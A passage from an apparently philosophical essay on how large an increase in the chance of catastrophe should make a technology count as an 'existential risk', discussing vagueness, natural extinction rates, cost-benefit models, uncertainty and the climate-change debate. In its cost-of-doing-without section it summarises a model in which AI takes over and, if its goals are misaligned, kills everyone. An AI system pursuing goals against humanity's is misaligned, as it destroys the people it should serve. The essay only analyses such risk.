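Courts, regulators and companies have given Marta and Joel plenty of numbers, but little reason to adopt any of them as θ. Suppose they try to choose a value themselves, and first agree that a technology that adds ten percentage points to the chance of existential catastrophe is an existential risk. Surely a technology that adds a billionth of a point less is one too, since nobody could measure the difference or would have reason to care about it. The same goes for a technology a billionth of a point below that. After ten billion such steps, Marta and Joel have to say that a technology that adds nothing to the chance of catastrophe is an existential risk.

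A technology that adds nothing to the chance of catastrophe isn't an existential risk. If adding a billionth of a percentage point can never turn a technology into one, then repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a machine certain to kill everyone isn't an existential risk either.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the original to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. In that version, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so a million grains don't make a heap. Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument fails, but they disagree about where. Their theories also differ on how to classify borderline cases, such as engineered pathogens if these add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

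### What to say about a borderline technology

According to *epistemicism*, one of the steps is false. "Existential risk" has an exact boundary, perhaps at 0.8317 points, and engineered pathogens are on one side of it, but nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks that the way people are disposed to use a word fixes its boundary. We can't know all those dispositions or exactly how they fix it, so anyone who classifies a borderline case correctly has been lucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even epistemicists find their view counterintuitive. It is especially hard to believe about "existential risk", a phrase in use only since 2002, whose users have rarely said how likely a catastrophe has to be for the phrase to apply.

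Delia Graff Fara proposed that the boundary of a vague term moves with the speaker's interests and is never where the speaker is looking. This may suit "existential risk" better than a fixed boundary. Someone choosing research projects and someone drafting a treaty have different reasons to care about the size of a risk, so both could be right even if only one of them calls engineered pathogens an existential risk.

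*Supervaluationists* treat a vague phrase as one whose definition is unfinished, and consider every reasonable way of completing it. Suppose any θ from 0.1 to 5 points would be reasonable. A technology that adds eight points is then definitely an existential risk, and one that adds 0.01 points definitely isn't. "Engineered pathogens are an existential risk" is neither true nor false, because it is true for some reasonable values of θ and false for others. Yet "either they are an existential risk or they aren't" is true, since it holds whatever value we choose. In the same way, it is true that there is a cut-off, even though no statement naming a particular number as the cut-off is true. Critics find this hard to accept. They also point out that the range of reasonable values seems to have sharp boundaries too, and that a sorites argument would work just as well on those.

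*Contextualists* look at what happens when people go through the steps one at a time. A committee might work down a long list of technologies, each a billionth of a point less dangerous than the one before. Hans Kamp argued that each verdict becomes part of the context for the next, so a committee that has just called one technology an existential risk should say the same of its neighbour. But nobody can accept all the steps together without contradiction. Diana Raffman adds that the committee will at some point stop applying the label, and will then also withdraw it from several technologies it has just accepted. It therefore never puts two neighbours on different sides of a line in the same context. Critics reply that this explains how people classify the technologies, but the puzzle is about the quantities themselves, whether or not anyone is classifying them.

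We can choose a line under any of these theories. A country can set its voting age at 18 without believing that people suddenly become wise at that age. It needs an exact age and a reason to prefer 18 to 8 or 80.

Greaves calls it "desirable" that α, the fraction of expected value an existential catastrophe must remove, is somewhat vague, because the concept she is defining is vague in the same way. This is a good reason if the aim is to describe how people use a term. A definition of baldness that specified 4,000 hairs, for example, would be wrong because people don't use the word that precisely.

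The vagueness of α also matters little, because Greaves's two suggested values, 50% and 90%, differ by less than a factor of two, and extinction would qualify under either. But Marta's and Joel's values for θ differ by a factor of fifty, and estimates for some of the best-known dangers fall in that range. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, one in thirty, is above Marta's value and below Joel's, and his estimate for nuclear war, one in a thousand, equals Marta's. If θ is vague over that whole range, the definition doesn't settle many of the cases people argue over.

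### Any increase at all

Zero is the least arbitrary value for θ, but almost everything would then count as an existential risk, because any action might lead to catastrophe. In Greaves's example, helping somebody across a road leads by chance to a dictatorship.

One could reply that helping didn't foreseeably raise the chance of a dictatorship. As Greaves says, *not* helping could just as easily have led to one, by an equally unpredictable route. On the evidence available beforehand, the two chances were equal, so p1 − p0 is zero and helping passes even this test.

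A technology's chances of causing and preventing a catastrophe, though, rarely cancel exactly. Bicycles, for example, have probably helped a few extremists get to their laboratories and kept a few virologists healthy. Anyone who thought about it for long enough might guess that one effect is very slightly larger, and with a θ of zero, that guess would decide whether bicycles are an existential risk. Seat belts must have saved the life of at least one dangerous person, so they would also qualify if we counted only the harm and ignored the protection.

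Greaves considers counting only the harm contained in an event itself, which would exclude the road-crossing. The deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami, for example, would count because they are part of the tsunami. She rejects this rule because most of the loss from an existential catastrophe lies in the future that would otherwise have followed. The rule would work even less well for technologies, since few cause harm at the moment they are invented.

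### The natural rate of extinction

People have always faced some danger of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and disease. We could call a technology an existential risk if it adds more danger of extinction than these natural hazards do. Unlike the figures from the benzene decision and the nuclear safety goals, this line would at least be about the survival of the species.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, set lower limits on the natural danger than Critch and Krueger's rough 1% per century. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

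> e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the rate had been one in 14,000 a year, our chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The same reasoning gives stricter limits if we accept less certainty, or start from the origin of the genus *Homo*:

| Record of survival | Yearly limit | Limit per century | Chance of surviving so long at that rate |
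|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10 |

A long record of survival might only show that we were lucky, since an extinct species can't study its own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction were very likely and science could arise at any time, the few species that survived to do science would mostly have developed it early, and so would have a shorter history than ours. In their simplest model, correcting for luck changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction could be large only if science almost never arises early, which they find implausible. The limits also fit other evidence, such as the extinction rates of mammals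 and the 1.7 million years for which *Homo erectus* survived.

The line has a rationale, whereas a figure like 0.1 or 5 points would otherwise be arbitrary. A technology that crosses it is a bigger threat to humanity than everything our ancestors faced, and it is useful to have a name for that. But the table gives upper limits, and the true natural rate could be far below all of them. A cautious person might put the line at 0.7 points because the natural rate is almost certainly below that, while someone using the best estimate of the rate might put it at 0.01 points or lower. Marta's 0.1 is a reasonable compromise. The limits also cover only extinction, so they omit natural disasters that would leave survivors unable to rebuild.

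Whether a technology crosses the line also depends on the period over which its risk is counted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take President Kennedy's lower figure for the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one such war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk that year was then more than four times their most cautious yearly limit. But it was only about 0.03 percentage points, so if the rest of the century were safe, nuclear weapons would fall below a line of 0.1 points per century. It would take about three more such crises to cross that line.

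A risk is also not acceptable just because it is natural. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, discuss a similar rule, which would let us ignore an artificial risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. They repeat the philosopher Martin Peterson's objection that some natural risks, such as radon, are far from negligible, and add that the rule depends on the mistaken idea that natural things are good. These objections count against using the natural rate as a limit on what to accept, but not against using it to mark when the danger from technology has become unusual.

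### The cost of doing without

A line can also come from a decision, since a ban is worth having only if the danger it removes outweighs the benefits it loses. That puts the line at

> θ = cost of avoiding T / value of survival

*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a model that gives such a line for AI. An imaginary planner, acting for humanity, chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and growth jumps to as much as 30% a year if its goals match ours. There is also a probability p that they don't match, in which case everyone dies at once. Write W₀ for the total wellbeing in the first future and W₁ for the total in the second if all goes well, with later wellbeing discounted at, say, 3% a year. The planner has no preference between the two when

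> (1 − p)W₁ = W₀, or p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends mostly on how quickly people tire of being richer. The model gives the wellbeing from consumption C as

> u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

where γ is risk aversion (the paper calls it θ). When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which grows without limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed 1/(γ − 1), however rich people become. People who are already close to that ceiling have little to gain from faster growth and almost everything to lose.

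The second column below gives the paper's results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. They match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is worth no more than death in the model. The third column gives the results of the same calculation if people consume 50 times that amount.

| Risk aversion γ | Largest acceptable risk | The same, starting at 50 times the break-even amount |
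|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The paper treats 1.5 as realistic, which puts the line at 0.28%, between Marta's and Joel's. But changing only the ratio moves the line to 8.8%, above both. A ratio of 47,000 is hard to defend, since few people would say that life is worth living until consumption falls to about a dollar a year. The paper also warns that a person's attitude to financial risk may be a poor guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. The model shows what the line depends on, but it doesn't give a reliable number for it.

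The date of the catastrophe also matters. The planner with a γ of 1.5 would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if the extinction were at least 196 years away. That planner would therefore reject an AI certain to kill everyone in 150 years, even though it adds nothing to the risk over the next century.

With a discount rate of 3%, people living five hundred years from now hardly count. If they count fully, the value of survival is enormous and the line moves towards zero. Suppose giving up a technology would be as bad as losing a million lives. If only the eight billion people alive today are at stake, the line is one in 8,000, or about 0.01 percentage points. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are at stake, it is one in ten billion, so Greaves can say that even a tiny reduction in existential risk might have a very high expected value.

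*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. One objection is Pascal's mugging, named after a story about a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claim could justify handing over the wallet, or banning almost anything. The paper replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because people's estimates of the chance of disaster from AI are far from tiny. This is a fair defence of worrying about AI, but θ has to work for every technology, including those whose chance of causing disaster really is tiny.

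Two considerations keep the line from falling close to zero. First, humanity may not have 10^16 lives ahead of it even if it survives this century. If every century carries Ord's risk of one in six, we can expect to last about six centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is 60 billion lives, and the line rises to one in 60,000. Second, a ban may make future people worse off. If doing without a technology makes every future life 0.1% worse, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of future lives, so the line stays at 0.1 percentage points however long the future is.

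Even with the right numbers, a decision-based line makes an odd definition. Suppose a nerve gas nobody needs and a cure for cancer whose methods could also produce a plague each add half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The gas would be an existential risk, but the cure might not be, because we would lose too much by giving it up. Lundgren and Stefánsson separate the question of whether a risk is negligible from the question of whether it is acceptable. A patient may reasonably accept a high risk of side effects from a good medicine, but that doesn't make the risk negligible. In the same way, we might decide that an existential risk is worth taking.

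### Asteroids

Any of these lines, apart from zero, would exclude asteroids, although almost every list of existential risks includes them. Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids is one in a million this century, or 0.0001 percentage points, a thousandth of Marta's θ. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, an asteroid at least five kilometres across hits the Earth about once in six million years. Even if every such impact killed everyone, the risk would be less than 0.002 points per century, still well below θ.

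People who call something an existential risk may mean that, however unlikely it is, it could end humanity by itself, or that humanity would probably be finished if it happened. For example, people still count asteroids as an existential risk after learning how rare they are.

The best reply is that an asteroid strike is an event, whereas a technology is not. Calling an asteroid strike an existential risk means that a large enough strike would be an existential catastrophe, which can be true however rare strikes are. Calling engineered pathogens an existential risk can't mean the same, because pathogens may sit in a freezer for decades without harming anyone. To describe the risk from a technology, we have to say how much more likely it makes a catastrophe, which is why we need θ.

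This reply lets people count asteroids as an existential risk and still keep θ, but it also gives them an easy way to avoid θ. Someone who calls AI an existential risk and is then asked for a probability can say she only meant that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe. Joel could agree with that and still think a takeover is almost impossible.

### Forty small parts

Suppose the line is set at 0.1 percentage points, and a technology adds two points to the chance of catastrophe. If its makers describe it as forty separate technologies that each add 0.05 points, all of them fall below the line, although the total danger is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dorothy Edgington on a similar case, in which a dieter doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make.

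Lundgren and Stefánsson use the same problem to argue against ignoring small risks. To put numbers on their argument, suppose that a chemical gives each person in a town of 10,000 a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The chance that it will kill anyone in the town is about 1%, so the council ignores the risk. If a thousand such towns do the same, about ten people will die. Assessing all the towns together avoids this mistake. But a regulator would then have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, and predict which other chemicals people will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody can do that.

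Terje Aven and Alireza Seif replied that ignoring small risks is still useful in practice, according to Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently *abnormal* instead of those that are sufficiently improbable. This should make splitting harder, since dividing a possibility into forty parts makes each part less probable but no more abnormal. It doesn't help much with θ, however, because human extinction would be about as abnormal as anything could be, whichever technology caused it.

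A better answer for θ is to add up the parts before comparing the total with the line. If one law or treaty could stop all forty, they count as one technology that adds two points. If different people decide about each part at different times, Marta can keep a running total. The first two parts bring it to 0.1, and the third takes it over the line. Her forecasts of later parts may be wrong, but she can correct the total as they arrive. This method is awkward because the third part is no more dangerous than the first, so it is better to call the three together an existential risk than to single out the third.

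A running total works only if people keep track of increases below θ. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* gives another reason to do so, using the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer. Anyone who ignored that risk would have to call the paints equally good, but the safer one is plainly better. So we can use θ to decide when to call something an "existential risk", but falling below it doesn't make a danger acceptable or excuse anyone from reducing it when they easily can.

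### Estimates on both sides of the line

A line is of little use if nobody knows which side a technology is on. Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts nuclear war between about 0.03% and 0.3%, with Marta's line in the middle, and AI between about 3% and 30%, a range that includes Joel's line. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls a factor of three surprisingly precise, and suggests that even the order of magnitude may stay uncertain after years of research. Estimates from different people vary far more, and those for AI run from almost zero to almost 100%.

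More careful arithmetic can't remove all of this uncertainty. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. He distinguishes risk, where we can give probabilities, from uncertainty, and argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of the overall danger. Option uncertainty is uncertainty about what our choices would lead to, even in circumstances we understand. For example, we may not know whether a pause in AI research would make the next system safer or give a more reckless developer the lead. State-space uncertainty is uncertainty about whether we have overlooked a relevant possibility, as people once overlooked nuclear winter.

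*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to be useful to governments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to this sort of worry with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching it in 1986 had to rely on their judgment of the evidence because they had no large statistical trials. When doing nothing is itself a choice, we have to use the rough estimates we have.

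Someone who has to apply θ can best handle this uncertainty by averaging over it. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 90% chance that a technology adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that it adds five. The average is about half a point, which is above her θ, so she should call the technology an existential risk even though it probably adds less than θ. Because p1 and p0 are degrees of confidence, this average is the increase in risk given what she knows.

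However, this average depends heavily on the probability Marta gives the less likely possibility, because nearly all of it comes from there. If she gave the five-point increase a 1% chance instead of 10%, the average would be 0.06 points, below her line, and she may have no good evidence for choosing between 1% and 10%. Also, when people make very uncertain estimates of many dangers, the highest estimates are often high partly because of errors, so the technologies that seem furthest above the line are likely to be less dangerous than they look.

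Marta could therefore report how much of her answer rests on evidence. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates one way to do this with a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. We might put the probability of rolling a star at one third, but we know of only one star among the six sides, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two figures shows how much we don't know.

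Suppose that 30% of the evidence, weighted by its strength, indicates that a technology adds more than 0.1 points, 20% indicates that it adds less, and the rest fits either view. The Belief that the technology is above Marta's line is then 30%, and the Plausibility is 80%. She could call a technology an existential risk when the Belief is high, and deny that it is one when the Plausibility is low. Neither condition holds here, so she should say that nobody knows yet.

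## Whether the yes-or-no question should be dropped

If nobody knows whether a technology raises the chance of catastrophe enough to count as an existential risk, one option is to stop classifying technologies this way. Several researchers recommend this. They have made the case most fully in a long dispute over whether climate change is an existential risk, which they think is the wrong question to ask.

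### The dispute over climate change

People who say climate change is not an existential risk usually begin with the direct effects of heat. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, a guide for people choosing careers, considers an extreme case of about 13°C of warming. Outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics, and one expert thought that drought and failed harvests would kill hundreds of millions of people. But plenty of land would stay cool enough to live on, so 80,000 Hours puts the chance that warming directly causes extinction at less than one in a million. It separately guesses about one in 10,000 for climate change's contribution to other dangers, mainly through conflict.

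According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead concludes that climate change is not an existential risk "of more than negligible likelihood". His best guess for the indirect risk is about one in 100,000, and he struggled to get his estimate above one in 1,000. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000 over the next hundred years.

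Ord's figure is 0.1 percentage points, the indirect figure from 80,000 Hours is 0.01, and Halstead's is 0.001. Joel, whose θ is five points, would say that climate change is not an existential risk whichever figure he believed. Marta's θ is 0.1 points, which even Ord's figure does not exceed. Ord, 80,000 Hours and Halstead could therefore all deny that climate change is an existential risk by either standard, even though the largest estimate is a hundred times the smallest.

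Some of that gap arises because the two estimates count different outcomes. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and disasters that become unstoppable this century but arrive later. 80,000 Hours' direct figure covers only extinction. A commenter on *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* guesses that Ord's figure is much higher than the typical expert's estimate of the chance of extinction. That may be true, but Ord and the experts could still agree about extinction if most of his 0.1 percentage points came from other outcomes.

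The increase in risk also depends on the baseline. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) gives estimates of about 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and about 2.1°C if governments keep their promises. Measured against a pre-industrial climate, the increase in risk under current policies includes the effects of all 2.7 degrees. A government deciding whether to keep its promises needs to know how much riskier 2.7 degrees is than 2.1, which is presumably a much smaller increase.

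Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether humanity would survive extreme heat. Showing that people *could* survive doesn't show that they would. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, discusses Ord's point that even 20°C of warming would leave some coasts and high ground where the human body could cope. Those places might have poor soil or too little rain, and the survivors might fail to organise themselves. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, likewise objects that Ord asks whether the whole Earth would become uninhabitable, which is a different question from whether humanity would die out.

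The indirect effects are harder still. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, checked his figure by asking how much of the danger from nuclear war is due to climate change. He thought the share was probably much less than 10%. If nuclear war has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in existential catastrophe, a 1% share puts climate change's contribution through nuclear war at one in 100,000, and a 10% share puts it at one in 10,000. Someone who put the share at 50% would get one in 2,000.

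The 2022 version of the guide put the direct risk at about one in 10,000 and the indirect risk at no more than ten times that. The direct estimate has since fallen by a factor of a hundred, and the indirect one by only a factor of ten. There was never much reason to calculate the indirect risk from the direct one, since a danger that can't kill everyone by itself may still lead to many wars.

Many people on the other side of the dispute give no figure. Kemp says we don't know whether climate change could lead to human extinction, and that the same is true of every other suspected cause. In one online exchange, a critic of the question said that "existential risk due to" a particular thing doesn't really exist. When pressed, he guessed that climate change raises the total risk by between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Ord's estimate is inside that range, and the figure from 80,000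 Hours is near the bottom of it. The two sides still disagree about wars and failing governments, but they are closer than their yes-or-no answers suggest.

### Harth's argument

*Existential Risk is a single category* makes the simplest case for dropping the question. Harth argues that the total risk is what matters, whatever its causes, and concludes that we need to ask only how much climate change contributes to it. We would then lose nothing by no longer asking whether climate change is an existential risk.

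The point about totals is right, and a commenter unintentionally strengthened it. He objected that a climate policy could make things worse by slowing economic growth and leaving societies less able to cope with disasters. Harth replied that this is a reason to ask about the total risk. Someone who looked only at "existential risk from climate change" would see that risk fall and might never notice that the total had risen.

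The next step is weaker, because how much a danger contributes doesn't determine how much a policy would help. Suppose climate change adds 0.1 points and AI adds 10. If a sum of money could prevent a tenth of the climate risk but only one part in 2,000 of the AI risk, it would remove 0.01 points if spent on climate change and 0.005 if spent on AI. The money would do more good on climate change, although AI contributes a hundred times as much. We would also have to ask whether there is a better way to prevent the same harm. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone worried about climate change causing a great-power war may do better to work on preventing such wars directly.

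The yes-or-no question is still useful once we ask about contributions, because it can be easier to answer. Halstead is very unsure whether the indirect risk is one in 100,000, but he could hardly find assumptions that took it above one in 1,000. He can therefore answer "no" to Marta with more confidence than he can give her a number.

### Three reasons from Beard and Kemp

Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, give three reasons for calling the yes-or-no question about climate change misguided. Two of them are that whether something threatens our existence is a matter of likelihood rather than a binary, and that researchers often confuse an existential risk with an event that could be an existential catastrophe. Both points are correct, but neither rules out a yes-or-no question, which only requires people to agree on a threshold, as they do for the voting age. People who argue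 about existential risk have not agreed on one.

Beard and Kemp's second reason is that climate change affects different people in different ways, and its effects depend on the state of the world. They think 3°C of warming might be entirely manageable in a world with good technology, trusted institutions and cooperation between states, but could be catastrophic in a divided world that was mass-producing autonomous weapons.

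We can still calculate an average. If the warming adds 0.01 points in the cooperative world and 1 point in the divided one, and we think the two are equally likely, it adds about half a point. But the average doesn't show that a government could prevent nearly all of the danger by making the world more cooperative, even if the temperature stayed the same. A government would want to know that, which is a good reason to report the scenarios separately. The same reason applies to AI and engineered pathogens, whose dangers also depend on who has them and how well states cooperate.

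Kemp takes the argument further with a story. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and Western countries are spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight. This increases international tension, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, so the survivors face rapid warming after a nuclear winter, while a modified smallpox virus spreads from an abandoned laboratory. Eventually all the survivors die. Kemp concludes that "no single hazard is an existential risk".

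That doesn't follow, because if the survivors would have recovered without the warming, then the warming turned a terrible century into extinction. By the removal test, the warming adds to the risk, and the war and the virus may too.

The third reason is that "existential risk" is too vague for anyone to answer the question. Beard and Kemp complain that the best-known definitions depend on an author's vision of a high-tech future or on an undefined idea of our "potential". In Kemp's example, economic growth is an existential risk if it will eventually cause a global collapse, as the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned. But limiting growth to avoid the collapse is also an existential risk on Bostrom's later definition, because people may then never reach the advanced technology that this definition treats as part of humanity's potential.

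Asking how much climate change contributes to existential risk has the same problem, because the term "existential risk" is still vague. Beard and Kemp therefore propose naming what is under threat, such as humanity as a whole or global industrial society, and then asking what climate change contributes to that risk in particular scenarios. Naming what is under threat is a clear improvement, but it makes the yes-or-no question clearer too. For example, "Does climate change add more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction by 2126?" isn't vague, though it is hard to answer.

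The threshold also tends to reappear under another name. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define extinction risk as a probability and an "extinction threat" as a "plausible and significant contributor" to it. They admit that "plausible" and "significant contributor" are ambiguous, and they define "endgame territory" as the levels of warming and social fragility that people judge "sufficiently probable" to make climate change an extinction threat. Someone still has to decide how large a contribution is significant and what probability is sufficient, which is the same problem as choosing θ.

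### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

Baum keeps the yes-or-no question and argues that our uncertainty makes "yes" more likely to be the right answer. The paper is about global catastrophic risk, which usually has a lower severity threshold, but the reasoning also applies to existential risk.

Suppose our best guess is that some danger will kill 10% of humanity, and that a global catastrophe means the death of at least 25%. If our uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is five points, the chance is about one in 740, which is nearly 5,000 times as high even though the best guess is the same.

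Baum defines a global catastrophic risk as anything with a chance above zero of causing a global catastrophe. To exclude trivial cases, Baum adds a minimum probability, P_min, which plays the same role as θ, but does not give it a value. Baum would treat a danger as nontrivial until research shows that it could be catastrophic only in trivially rare cases, and therefore counts climate change as nontrivial.

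This puts the burden of proof on whoever answers "no", much as OpenAI did with its threshold for cyberattacks. Almost any new technology would therefore count as an existential risk until shown otherwise, so the rule doesn't single out climate change. 80,000 Hours points out that our estimates for AI and pandemics could be too low as well, and that scientists may understand the climate better than either. *Extinction of the human species* explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has narrowed its likely range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, which is now 2.5°C to 4°C. That makes the worst outcomes less likely, though some extreme ones remain possible.

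Readers who accept the same estimate can also reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether they call it "nontrivial" or "negligible." Halstead's one in 100,000 is negligible according to the summary of his report, but it would be nontrivial if P_min were one in a million. Anyone choosing between two dangers needs to know their sizes because, as Baum accepts, both can have an equal claim to the label and still differ greatly in size.

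### What categories are for

The best reason to keep some categories is that people have to choose. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, says it "can't avoid prioritisation". In 2024 it moved climate change off its list of the most pressing problems and placed it alongside global health. Its reasons included the low risk of extinction, falling forecasts of warming, and the more than $1 trillion a year the world already spends on the problem.

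In the same update, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming into its top group because the suffering is so large in scale and so little money is spent on preventing it. It considers the problem roughly as pressing as the risk from nuclear weapons. So an organisation that cares a great deal about existential risk did not group problems by whether they count as existential risks.

Other institutions can't avoid the label so easily. A foundation whose charter limits it to existential risks has to decide which applications are eligible. If it receives two hundred, it can't study each one fully, so even a rough threshold would help it choose which to examine closely. The threshold has to be low for this purpose, because a project that is wrongly let through can still be rejected after study, while one that is wrongly turned away will never be studied.

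Beard and Kemp make the fair complaint that many researchers conclude from the answer "no" that climate change isn't an important topic in their field. Kemp adds that warming of 3°C or more accounts for less than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports, although over 60% of the IPCC authors in a *Nature* survey expected at least that much. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study the worst cases, but reply that IPCC reports also overemphasise catastrophic scenarios. Whoever is right about the reports, Joel's "no" means only that he thinks the increase is at most five percentage points, which would be a poor reason to stop studying something that might add two.

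Replacing the label with "it contributes" also has a drawback, because the phrase fits an increase of any size and so is true of nearly everything. Badly priced water, a failed harvest or a nationalist newspaper could each contribute by worsening relations between India and Pakistan.

Using "existential risk" too loosely causes the opposite problem. Convergence Analysis warns of "concept creep" when people apply the term to disasters that would leave most of humanity's potential intact. The term can also be stretched to cover very small probabilities. If it is applied to every danger with a one in a million chance of ending humanity, people will learn to assume the chance is tiny, and they will no longer be alarmed when the term is used for a danger with a one in ten chance.

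Different causes also need different remedies. Harth was asked whether nuclear war and climate change are too different for a single policy to prevent both. They probably are, since an energy ministry can close coal plants but can't dismantle warheads. In *Existential Risk is a single category*, Harth allows for this by letting us study each factor separately, as long as we don't ignore part of its effect. This is a good reason to keep a separate entry for each danger, but we can do that without dividing them into existential risks and the rest.

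### Stating the number and the line

A reasonable compromise is to report the increase in risk, with its baseline, time horizon and uncertainty, and to use the label "existential risk" only if we also state the threshold for it. Marta could still call a technology an existential risk, provided she added that she means it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

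Kemp would object to the numbers. He calls Ord's figure for climate change largely baseless, and notes that even the best forecasters of world events have little accuracy more than a year ahead. The hundredfold change in the estimate from 80,000 Hours suggests he has a point. But "significant contributor" is also a judgment about size, and leaving out the figure doesn't improve the evidence for it. People who can't give even a wide range can describe the scenarios that worry them without using the label.

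For an imaginary technology, a fleet of mirrors in orbit that cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight, a full statement might read:

> If states build the mirrors under present treaties, we put the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2126 at 3.4%. If they never build them, and emissions fall as governments now plan, we put it at 3.0%. The mirrors therefore add 0.4 percentage points. Wars over who controls them, and sudden warming if they fail, add 0.6 points, while preventing warming subtracts 0.2. The true effect could reasonably range from a decrease of 0.1 points to an increase of 1.5, mostly because we don't know how states would behave in a crisis. We call a technology an existential risk if our average estimate of the increase is above 0.1 points, so we call the mirrors one.

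Joel can accept every figure in this statement and still decline to use the label, without seeming to disagree about the mirrors. Someone who thinks the mirrors would prevent 0.7 points of climate risk instead of 0.2 will conclude that they make humanity slightly safer, and can point to the figure in dispute. A government can see that a treaty on who controls the mirrors might remove much of the danger while keeping the cooling. If there is only room for one sentence, it could be: "We estimate that the mirrors would add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of extinction or permanent collapse by 2126, compared with never building them, though they might add as much as 1.5 points or slightly reduce the chance."
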